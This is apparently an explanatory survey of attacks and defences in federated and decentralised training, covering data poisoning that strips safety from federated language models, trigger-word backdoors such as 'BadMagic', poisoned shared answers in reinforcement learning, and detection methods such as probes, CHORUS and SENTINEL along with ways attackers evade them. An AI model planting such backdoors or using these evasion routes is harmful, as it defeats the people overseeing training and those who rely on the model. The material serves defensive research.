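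SLVR and four checks based on length, distance or direction all did about equally well against standard attacks. When 10% of clients were malicious and tailored their attack to the defence, SLVR reached about 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best of the other checks reached 29%. On handwritten digits, the difference was only about one percentage point.

A malicious client can also falsify the sample it provides for testing. Choi and colleagues allowed for this by letting attackers give every malicious model the highest possible score and every honest model the lowest. SLVR still did well, probably because a group of 21 testers contained only about two attackers on average, and discarding the extreme scores usually removed the attackers' scores.

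The same step is bad for the clinic with unusual patients. If it is the only tester whose patients benefit from its update, the score it reports will be among the five highest, and the system will discard that score. The average then depends on the other hospitals, which may see no benefit.

SLVR also changes what an attacker could steal, because if too many of the computers collude, they can reconstruct training examples as well as updates. It keeps data private only if most of the computers are honest, so with three computers, two colluding would be enough.

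*MUDGUARD* (2022) aims to protect a federation even if most of its clients are malicious. It combines cryptography with differential privacy and groups similar updates. Grouping alone can't identify the honest group, and Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that updates alone can't guarantee a good shared model when half or more of the clients are malicious. To work under those conditions, a system therefore needs another source of information or has to give up training one model for everybody.

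### Hardware that shows which program ran

Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program running there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A phone can check the signature and release its data only if the fingerprint matches an approved program.

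Google's newest federated system uses sealed hardware in this way. A program running there could in principle apply any filter, including Krum, to individual clients' updates and release only the final model.

Users have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the processor, and somebody has to read the published programs and check that they do what Google says. A weakness in the hardware could be serious because the server holds the encrypted examples themselves. The protection also starts only after the upload, so if somebody types nonsense on purpose, the phone encrypts it and the approved program trains on it like any other text.

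A client, too, could use attestation to show that it ran the agreed training program. This would stop it from multiplying its update by 100 or inventing one without training. In open training runs, few volunteers are likely to have suitable hardware, so an organiser may instead check some of the work by repeating it.

### A valid proof can still cover false data

Suppose a hospital enters one diagnosis under the code for another and otherwise follows the rules. Its update has a normal length, so the hospital can give RoFL a valid proof and pass EIFFeL's checks. Attested hardware would confirm that the hospital ran the right program. SLVR might give the update a low score, but only if enough of the other hospitals have patients with that disease and code it correctly.

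RoFL proves that an update's length is within a limit, and attestation proves which program ran. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows whether a patient's diagnosis is correct. A client could pass the length check without training on anything, by sending an update of zero.

A more ambitious proof might show that an update came from correct training on a particular set of records, but the hospital would still choose the records. A scanner could sign each image to show where it came from, but a doctor would still have to supply the diagnosis and could be mistaken or lying.

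### Limiting influence with clipping and noise

If nobody can verify the data, the server can at least limit how much any client changes the model. The clipping and noise used for differential privacy do this as a side effect. In the version that protects whole clients, the noise has to be large enough to hide whether any one client took part, which also makes it harder for that client to force a particular result. Suppose the finished model would contain a certain backdoor with probability p if the attacker stayed away. Ignoring the small allowance δ, its probability with k malicious clients is at most

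e^(kε) × p

If ε is 1 and p is 1%, one malicious client can raise the probability to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. At the ε of 9.22 in the keyboard test by Augenstein and colleagues, it would set no limit even for one client.

Under secure aggregation, the server can't shorten individual updates, so clients have to do it themselves, and a malicious client can refuse. RoFL therefore requires each client to prove that its update is within the length limit.

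In some federations, each client instead adds noise before it sends anything, which protects its data from a curious server. This often protects single training examples, not whole clients. The formula above is then little help, because a malicious client controls all its examples and can also leave out the noise.

### When the noise hides an attack

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in federations where clients add their own noise. The experiments used three image datasets and one of tweets, with 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. Usually 20% of the participants were malicious.

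The first two attacks were simple. In one, malicious clients added the agreed noise, which made them hard to distinguish from honest clients but also weakened their backdoor. Leaving the noise out made the backdoor stronger, but some filters could then detect the malicious clients.

The new RING attack avoids this trade-off by using much the same idea as secure aggregation. The malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks like an honest, noisy one, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates, leaving the backdoor in place.

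The table shows how often the backdoor worked on handwritten digits, in per cent, with six malicious clients in each round:

| Defence | Agreed noise | No noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight | 95.6 | 10.7 | 100.0 |
| Flame | 69.3 | 11.4 | 100.0 |
| MESAS | 79.6 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| FreqFed | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FLShield | 82.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |

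Flame, MESAS and FreqFed look for groups of similar updates, DeepSight examines how each client's model behaves, and FLShield has clients test the models. Each of the simple attacks failed against at least one defence, but RING worked against all six. Multi-Krum kept 97% of RING's malicious updates but only 42% of the honest ones. RING's success rate averaged 90.3% across the four datasets and six defences, compared with 57.5% for attackers that added the agreed noise and 51.9% for those that added none.

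These results don't show that differential privacy always fails as a defence. If the server adds the noise and honest clients add none, RING has no client noise to imitate. The privacy protection was also weak in the tests on harder image datasets, where an ε of 20 allowed one training example to make a result up to about 485 million times as likely.

The attack also needs several malicious clients in the same round. With two, its success rate against MESAS on handwritten digits fell to 4%, because their noise was easier to recognise. When the server picked clients at random, RING succeeded at least 81% of the time with 10% of clients malicious, but was less reliable with 5%. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, a share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, a round of 50 phones would include two attackers about once in 80,000 rounds, whereas two dishonest hospitals in a federation of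 ten would both take part in every round.

With secure aggregation, the attackers wouldn't need RING's disguise. Li and colleagues point out that the server couldn't run any filter that inspects individual updates, so malicious clients could leave out the noise unnoticed. Making clients prove that their updates are within a length limit would help less than usual, because noise makes honest updates longer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a million parameters has a length of about 10. If an honest update normally has a length of 1 before noise is added, a limit that accepts the noisy version would also accept a backdoor update ten times that length.

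Li and colleagues considered several countermeasures. Randomly discarding updates reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. A strict deadline might exclude the attackers, who need extra time to coordinate. But Li and colleagues estimated that an honest client would finish in about 5.9 seconds and an attacker in 6.7, so an honest hospital with a slow connection could easily miss a six-second deadline. Adding more noise at the server cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but also cut the model's accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, hardly better than guessing.

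## Federated fine-tuning of language models

An attacker who wants to make a chatbot unsafe may not need to disguise their updates, because training a language model to answer harmful requests changes it in much the same way as training it to answer ordinary ones. A malicious client can therefore follow the agreed procedure and send updates that look like an honest client's.

### Instruction tuning with small adapters

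A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests, using examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Organisations may do this tuning in a federation when the best examples are in clinical, financial or legal documents that they can't pool.

Training a model with billions of parameters and sending it over a network in every round is expensive. Federations therefore often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition called an adapter. In place of an original table of parameters, W₀, the model uses

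W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here B is a tall table with r columns, A is a wide table with r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Each client trains A and B on its own examples and sends both tables to the server, which averages them much as FedAvg averages whole models.

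### Three malicious clients out of ten

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to show that a few clients can make a federated language model unsafe. They tuned Llama 2 7B for 100 rounds with ten clients that held 500 examples each, and the server picked three clients per round.

Seven honest clients held real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Three malicious clients held harmful requests with full answers. In some runs these came from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people have marked unsafe answers. In others, the researchers had another open model write dangerous questions and told it to answer them without considering the consequences. The malicious clients followed the agreed training procedure, so this was data poisoning.

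MD-Judge, a language model, classified the tuned model's answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage it classified as safe. The last column gives the best result among six older defences, including Krum and the median.

| Honest data | Harmful data | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, best older defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 27.88 |
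| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.15 | 11.35 | 16.73 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 14.04 |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.27 | 5.78 | 10.19 |

With LMSYS-Chat and generated harmful data, the attack lowered the model's safety score by 55 points. Its helpfulness score on ordinary questions was unchanged at 4.19 out of 10, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would not have noticed the attack.

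Ye and colleagues' summary says that older defences gained at most 4 points, but their own tables show a larger gain. Krum gained 5.4 points in the second row. On a cruder measure, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the DnC filter raised the score from 30.6% to 45.6% with WildChat and generated data. A model can pass this check by apologising and then giving the dangerous instructions anyway. MD-Judge rated only 9.0% of the same model's answers as safe, so at least four-fifths of the answers that passed the phrase check were unsafe by its standard.

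The experiment was also a hard test for the older defences. With three clients per round, the attackers were in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and Krum's original guarantee applies only with at least five updates, even if just one client is bad. These results alone therefore don't show how well the same filters would work with more clients per round.

### Why the updates look alike

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to harmless and harmful examples teaching the model similar behaviour. If one client trains on a request for a bread recipe and another on a request for a bomb recipe, each with a detailed answer, both examples make the model more likely to start explaining and less likely to refuse. To test this, they compared the updates of ten clients, four of them malicious, and found that the malicious updates did not form a separate cluster. Krum gave zero weight to two honest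 clients.

Malicious updates can lie close to honest ones and still differ from them in a consistent way. Suppose two honest clients send (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and two malicious ones send (10, 1) and (−10, 1). The honest updates are 20 apart, while each malicious update is only 1 away from an honest one, so distance doesn't help to tell the groups apart, but the second number separates them perfectly. A server could learn to use that number if it had labelled examples of honest and malicious updates.

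*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect malicious clients. Before the federation starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and trains the probe to tell their adapters apart, using changes in the model's first layer. During training, the server reduces the weight of clients that the probe classifies as malicious.

They first repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With LMSYS-Chat, generated harmful data and three malicious clients out of ten, Llama's MD-Judge score fell from 75.77 to 12.31. With two malicious clients, it fell to 15.96. Against three, the best of seven older defences, Multi-Krum, scored 15.38, while the three versions of the probe scored between 74.42 and 79.04. The attack works on newer models too, but the claim that malicious updates can't be told apart from benign ones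 holds only for methods that don't use labelled examples.

The strongest version of the probe relies on the client's cooperation, because each client trains a second adapter that the server uses only for inspection. A malicious client could train that adapter on harmless text. Another version inspects the adapter that the client contributes, and it scored 78.08 in the same test. However, it rates clients only during the first 20 of the 100 rounds, because the probe becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. An attacker could behave well for those 20 rounds and then attack.

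The probe also needs all clients to start from the same random adapter values, and it may need retraining for each base model. It was trained and tested on different examples from the same collections, so it may partly have learned to recognise their style. A better test would have the attacker use harmful text from elsewhere.

It is less clear how much the attack threatens today's largest models. The models in both studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 without chat training. Most of the safe behaviour that model lost was therefore behaviour it would have learned from the honest clients. Prior safety training may not help much, though. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, in two stages designed to overfit, cut a small Llama model's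 refusal rate from 74% to 6%.

### Repairing the combined model

Ye and colleagues' own remedy doesn't try to find the attackers. After the last round, the server trains the combined adapter further on 1,000 safe examples, which it can produce as follows:

1. It asks a language model to write harmful questions and ordinary ones.
2. It has the model answer the ordinary questions normally. For each harmful one, it adds a reminder that the question is dangerous and asks for a safe response.
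3. It trains the combined adapter on both kinds of example for 500 steps.

The ordinary examples are there to keep the model from becoming less helpful. The table gives MD-Judge scores for three sources of safe examples:

| Honest data | Harmful data | Before repair | Existing safety dataset | Another model | The attacked model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
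| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| WildChat | Generated | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

Models repaired with examples written by another model were safer than unattacked models. Part of the gain comes from ordinary safety training that the model had never received, since the same step raised the safety score of an unattacked WildChat model from 43.27 to 74.62. Even the attacked model could write useful safe answers when reminded of the danger, but training on them made the model somewhat less helpful. In the second row, the helpfulness score fell from 4.19 to 3.89, compared with 4.18 when another model wrote the examples.

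The attackers' generated data and the repair data used the same harmful questions, which could have made the repair look better than it is. This overlap probably isn't the main reason the repair succeeded, because it worked just as well against attacks that used BeaverTails data.

The repair needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. It should also help when the harm comes from honest clients that unknowingly hold toxic text, a problem that *FedDetox* (2026) tackles by filtering data on clients' devices. But if the federation resumes training, the attackers can start again, so the server would have to repeat the repair before each release.

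The method also relies on an honest server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a dishonest server can plant a backdoor without the clients' data. Above all, whoever runs the server has to know which behaviour to repair. Ye and colleagues knew that the attackers wanted the model to answer dangerous questions, so they trained it to refuse such questions and tested whether it did.

A provider can also make the model more resistant to harmful data before clients tune it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) takes this approach for a provider that never sees the tuning data or learns how much of it is harmful. The provider still has to choose in advance which safe behaviour to protect.

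### Would the repair remove a backdoor?

Ye and colleagues didn't test this, and there is good reason to doubt it. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests unless they contain the word "BadMagic". The server's repair examples don't contain that word, and the model already answers them correctly, so training on them changes very little. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training, although it didn't test federated models.

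Triggers can also be ordinary words. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) used "Firstly" as a trigger in a federation where every client was honest but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. An attacker could arrange this by publishing a contaminated dataset. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across ten clients, the backdoor worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

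The server's repair might weaken a backdoor triggered by "Firstly", because some of the ordinary examples it uses could pair that word with a normal answer. Those examples would almost certainly not include a rare string such as "BadMagic".

Zhao and colleagues call existing defences ineffective against this threat, but their results are mixed. Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Above half, both defences failed because poisoned updates were then typical. The researchers suggest that clients need better ways to clean their own data.

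### Looking for too much agreement

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea behind FoolsGold that attackers with a shared goal may send unusually similar updates. The server links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and excludes clients whose positions are unusual.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that malicious updates formed no cluster. Backdoor examples all teach the same response to the same trigger, while answers to many different harmful questions have less in common.

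When four of the ten clients were malicious, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest ones. FreqFed detected only 23%, although Zhao and colleagues had found that it worked well with a similar share of affected clients.

However, the comparison has a serious problem because the undefended model was much worse than guessing. Its perplexity was about 255,749, while a model that chose at random among 32,000 word fragments, the size of Llama 2's vocabulary, would score 32,000. FedGraph's model scored 353, which is far better but still poor. The detection rates may therefore not carry over to a federation that trains a usable model. Like FoolsGold, FedGraph could also miss a lone attacker.

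### Backdoors that make a model refuse

Attackers can also teach a model to refuse too much. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious clients can make a federated model refuse requests on a chosen topic. A safety score that rewards refusals would not reveal this. Ye and colleagues' repair would probably not fix it unless its ordinary examples covered that topic.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues connected 16 clients in a peer-to-peer network, where each exchanged adapters with a few neighbours. One client trained its adapter to refuse any request containing "BadMagic". Without a defence, the backdoor worked on average 48% to 63% of the time in the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting it barely appeared in the first 12 of 24 rounds and then spread quickly, so a test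 halfway through could have missed it.

Their defence, CHORUS, tests an adapter's behaviour in two ways. In the first test, a client gives the adapter a prompt containing an example of a refusal and an arbitrary word such as "Placid". A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. All the clients that received the adapter compare results and decide by majority vote whether to reject it.

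The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The clients collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each becomes when the prompt contains it as an example:

gain = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The log-probability is averaged over the word fragments in the phrase. Suppose the example raises their typical probability from 5% to 50% in the client's own adapter, a gain of 2.3 in average log-probability. If the same example raises it from 80% to 88% in the neighbour's adapter, the gain is only 0.1. This small gain suggests that the neighbour's adapter had already learned the phrase, so the client rejects that adapter.

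Together, the tests detected every malicious adapter in the main experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen3 8B. They cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.2% or less and rejected at most 4.7% of benign adapters. Another method, which compares the adapters' parameters, rejected more than a third of the benign ones.

CHORUS makes training take three to four times as long and needs an honest majority among every client's neighbours. Defenders don't need to know the trigger or the exact wording of the refusal to use it. But Biswas and colleagues designed it for refusals, so a backdoor that adds a malicious link to an otherwise normal answer would need a different test.

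### Federated preference training

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between answers. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, as *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the current model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, and q_w and q_l are the probabilities that the model assigned to them before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant.

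Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The loss is then 0.22. If an attacker swaps the two answers, the same model has a loss of 1.61, and further training pushes it back towards the harmful answer.

At the start of training, swapping a pair exactly reverses the change it produces. If seven honest clients and three attackers all used the same pairs, the attackers would cancel three of the honest contributions and leave 40% of the intended first step. On a topic that only the attackers' pairs cover, no honest contributions would counteract theirs.

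An attacker may need to poison only a small share of the training data. *FedDetox* cites a finding that poisoning 0.5% of the data can corrupt DPO. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes how Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preference data to plant a universal backdoor, a trigger that gets past a model's safety training on any request. The survey adds that larger models are not inherently more resistant. This evidence comes from training on pooled data, so it doesn't show how many clients an attacker would need to control in a federation.

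Research on federated preference learning has concentrated on clients who honestly disagree. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, claims the first proof that federated and peer-to-peer DPO converge when clients have different preferences, and shows how those differences affect training speed. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) handles the differences by grouping or combining models of clients' preferences. According to *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), existing methods remain highly sensitive to them.

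A server can't easily distinguish such disagreement from an attack, as with other unusual data. If one hospital wants a chatbot to give patients exact drug doses and another wants it to send them to a doctor, their first updates on the same prompts and answers point in opposite directions, as they would if one hospital had swapped the answers on purpose.

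## Open training runs on unvetted computers

Anyone with suitable hardware can join an open training run, and the organiser may know a participant only as an account number, whereas hospitals in a federation know who the other members are. The training data is usually public, so the organiser can check a participant's work by repeating it. But repeating all the participants' work would take as much computation as training the model alone.

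### Who trains this way, and what participants send

Several distributed training runs have admitted only approved participants. They include the runs for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter language model from the company Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that participants could join without approval. At least 70 participants, coordinated through the Bittensor blockchain, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this result is far behind the best current models. Each participant was also expected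 to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre processors, so the run was less open than the lack of an approval step suggests.

0G Labs (2026) disputes that this was the largest run of its kind, and says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. That claim comes from a press release, and a parameter count doesn't show how much training a model received or whether strangers took part. An opinion piece, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), reports that the company Pluralis ran distributed training of an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some in gaming machines. If that is accurate, the Pluralis run comes closer to a network of ordinary volunteers.

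Participants in these systems send three kinds of thing:

| What participants send | How they divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Each trains a complete copy of the model | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Activations and their gradients | Each holds only a few of the model's layers | SWARM, a framework for training over the internet |
| Written answers | Each writes answers, and the models learn from everybody's | SAPO, a method from the company Gensyn |

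Answers are by far the smallest of these, since an answer to a maths question is a short piece of text. By contrast, participants in the Covenant run needed about 70 seconds to exchange updates after every 20 minutes of training, even with heavy compression.

### Learning from shared answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program often checks only the format and the final result.

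Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. If answer i receives a reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose a model writes four answers, and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answer more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

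The advantage is a single number for the whole answer, so if a correct solution begins with an irrelevant slogan, training reinforces the slogan as strongly as the arithmetic. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that malicious participants can use this to teach honest participants' models unwanted behaviour.

The effect depends on how good the honest models already are. Suppose three of the 12 answers in a group come from an attacker who always gets the right result but adds the slogan. The other nine come from honest models and don't contain it.

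| Honest answers that are right | Advantage of each right answer | Total advantage of the three answers with the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | 5.2 |
| 1 of 9 | 1.41 | 4.2 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the answers without the slogan have a negative total in every row but the last. Early in training, when honest models fail most questions, an answer with the slogan is much more likely to be right than one without it. By the time the honest models can solve the questions, they may already have learned the slogan, and the reward does not penalise it.

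### A quarter of the participants

Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, in its version with 1.5 billion parameters. Three were honest and one was malicious. In each iteration the models trained on 32 questions with 12 answers each. The main tests used school mathematics, while a separate test used a coding version of the model. The results are averages over five runs:

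| What the attacker wanted | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase at the start of each solution | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 iterations |
| The belief that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% success |
| Programs that import the attacker's software library | More than 50% success |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the normal length |

Solutions with false arithmetic could still receive the full reward because it did not depend on the working. In one poisoned solution, two cartons of milk cost $5, but the total used the correct figure of $4. The honest models learned the error but not the correction, and their accuracy fell sharply on questions that involved the same arithmetic.

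The software library was harmless in the experiment. Its owner could make it malicious after the trained model was in use, so a review of the code during training might find nothing wrong.

When all participants answer the same questions, the attacker's answers are compared with honest ones, and the attack failed when the malicious share was very low. When each participant chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers, the attacker also controls what its answers are compared with, and the false-arithmetic attack lost little strength as the malicious share fell. An organiser can therefore make attacks harder by giving the same questions to several participants.

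Other simple precautions did little. Withholding the correct answers didn't prevent the attacks, since a capable attacker can usually work them out. A penalty for moving away from the original model gave minimal protection and slowed legitimate learning. The attacks also worked on a model with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer to succeed.

The experiments used small models, and a quarter of the participants were malicious. Blagoev and colleagues reported no attack on a live run and knew of no active system that paid participants for shared reinforcement learning.

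### Checking the words in an answer

Their first defence works when all participants have the same model. Each participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. Honest participants sample only from those 50, so any other token means the answer did not come from the agreed procedure.

This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the software library. It did not stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also had no effect on the padded answers, which the attacker had obtained from the shared model.

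The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It reads each answer and looks for mistakes or irrelevant material, and a rejected answer gets a reward of zero. The main experiments used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters that wrote out its criticisms before deciding. The table shows how often four judges accepted poisoned answers and good solutions from the dataset, in per cent:

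| Judge | False arithmetic | Irrelevant phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with written criticism | 1.5 | 3.8 | 74.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, decision only | 19.4 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, with written criticism | 7.4 | 38.0 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, with written criticism | 1.2 | 37.0 | 96.0 |

The judge in the first row was the strictest overall, but it rejected a quarter of the good solutions, which training then treats as failures and makes less likely. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest work but missed more than a third of the irrelevant phrases, perhaps because it mainly checked whether the mathematics was right.

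With the strict judge, the phrase and the library no longer spread. The false arithmetic still spread, and it lasted about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it. A few accepted answers can have a large effect early on, because the only success in a group of 12 has an advantage of 3.3. The test did not include an attacker who wrote answers designed to fool the judge.

Neither defence stopped the padded answers, because the extra reasoning was correct and written in the model's style. Limiting answer length would help, but a limit suited to easy questions could cut off legitimate solutions to hard ones. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting the limit separately for each task.

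They also tried having each model judge incoming answers itself, but the models accepted everything. Training rewarded them for high-scoring answers and never for rejecting malicious ones, so the reward favoured accepting any answer that scored well. The original attack is what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, and the same reward also made the models' own check against it ineffective.

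### Models split across machines

When a model is too large for one participant's hardware, the organiser can use pipeline parallelism, dividing the layers into stages and giving each participant one. A participant receives a list of numbers called activations from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients, which indicate how the activations should change to reduce the error, then travel back through the stages.

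If one participant sends false activations, every later stage works with bad input, and an honest participant further along may look like the source of the problem. Comparing updates doesn't address this, because the false activations enter before anyone has calculated an update.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

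new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the current activations

It does the same for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The verifier compares each participant's numbers with the running average using four measures of distance, including the share of values with the opposite sign. The permitted distance depends on the recent spread. Suppose the middle half of past distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0. The verifier usually starts by flagging any distance that differs from the median by at least 1.5 times the width of that range, which is 0.6 here, so the upper limit is 1.6. It adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare.

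Participants are normally banned after five violations, but an extreme violation results in an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a participant, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies caused by the same bad input.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 simulated participants, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. Two of the eight copies were malicious. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better. The loss without an attack was 3.82.

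| Tampering | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
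| Signs of 1% of gradient values reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL usually detected the tampering that would have ruined the model, but missed some that did less damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, tampering below a fixed threshold can move the result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. They describe the effect of undetected attackers as negligible, which seems to understate it, because a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 increases perplexity by about 18%.

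Reversed gradients probably escape detection because honest gradients point in many directions, so their running average is close to zero. A gradient and its exact opposite are then about equally far from the average.

The verifiers need the running average. When they compared activations only with the current average, more than three-quarters of the participants they flagged as malicious were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25. This is consistent with the argument for using earlier rounds in ordinary federated learning.

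### Who has to be honest

SENTINEL relies on trusted verifiers, honest participants in the first and last stages, and a warm-up period without attackers. In these experiments, the warm-up took the first 1,000 of 5,000 training steps. An organiser could arrange such a warm-up by starting the run on its own computers, but not if the run is open from the first day.

It also needs fewer than half of the participants in each stage to be malicious. The experiments ensured this by placing the same number of attackers in every stage. If an organiser instead assigned 128 participants at random, eight to each of 16 stages, and 32 were malicious, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate. With eight participants per stage and 95% confidence, the result is below zero, so the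 formula offers no guarantee. With 100 per stage, it allows about a third of participants to be malicious.

A defence can also remove honest participants. In a test with a mixture of attacks and three malicious participants out of eight in each stage, SENTINEL caught 92% of the attackers and kept the loss at 3.83, but about one in six of the participants it flagged as malicious was honest. In one test with a larger model, honest participants outnumbered attackers five to three among those it flagged. If participants are paid for their work, such mistakes could discourage them from joining.

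SENTINEL detected an attacker who knew how it worked and kept a similar running average, but this result covers only one way of adapting to the defence. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL does not address backdoors.

### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant who controls a single middle stage of a model can plant a backdoor without access to the training data or the model's written answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with 1 billion parameters, on conversations about finance, with the model split into four stages and the attacker controlling one.

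The backdoor made the model answer dangerous requests that contained a trigger word. With the trigger, only 6% of its responses to unsafe prompts were safe, compared with 80% after training without an attack. Its loss on financial conversations was almost unchanged, so an organiser who monitored the loss would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Further safety training didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked on just over 60% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger. This supports the doubts that safety examples can repair a federated chatbot after training.

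The attacker needed to know which layers it would control and the starting model, which would normally be public in an open run. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, and one participant held the whole stage. If seven honest participants had held copies of the same layers and averaged their updates with the attacker's, they would probably have weakened the backdoor. The organiser could also have compared the copies. The paper leaves countermeasures to future work.

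### Repeating the work

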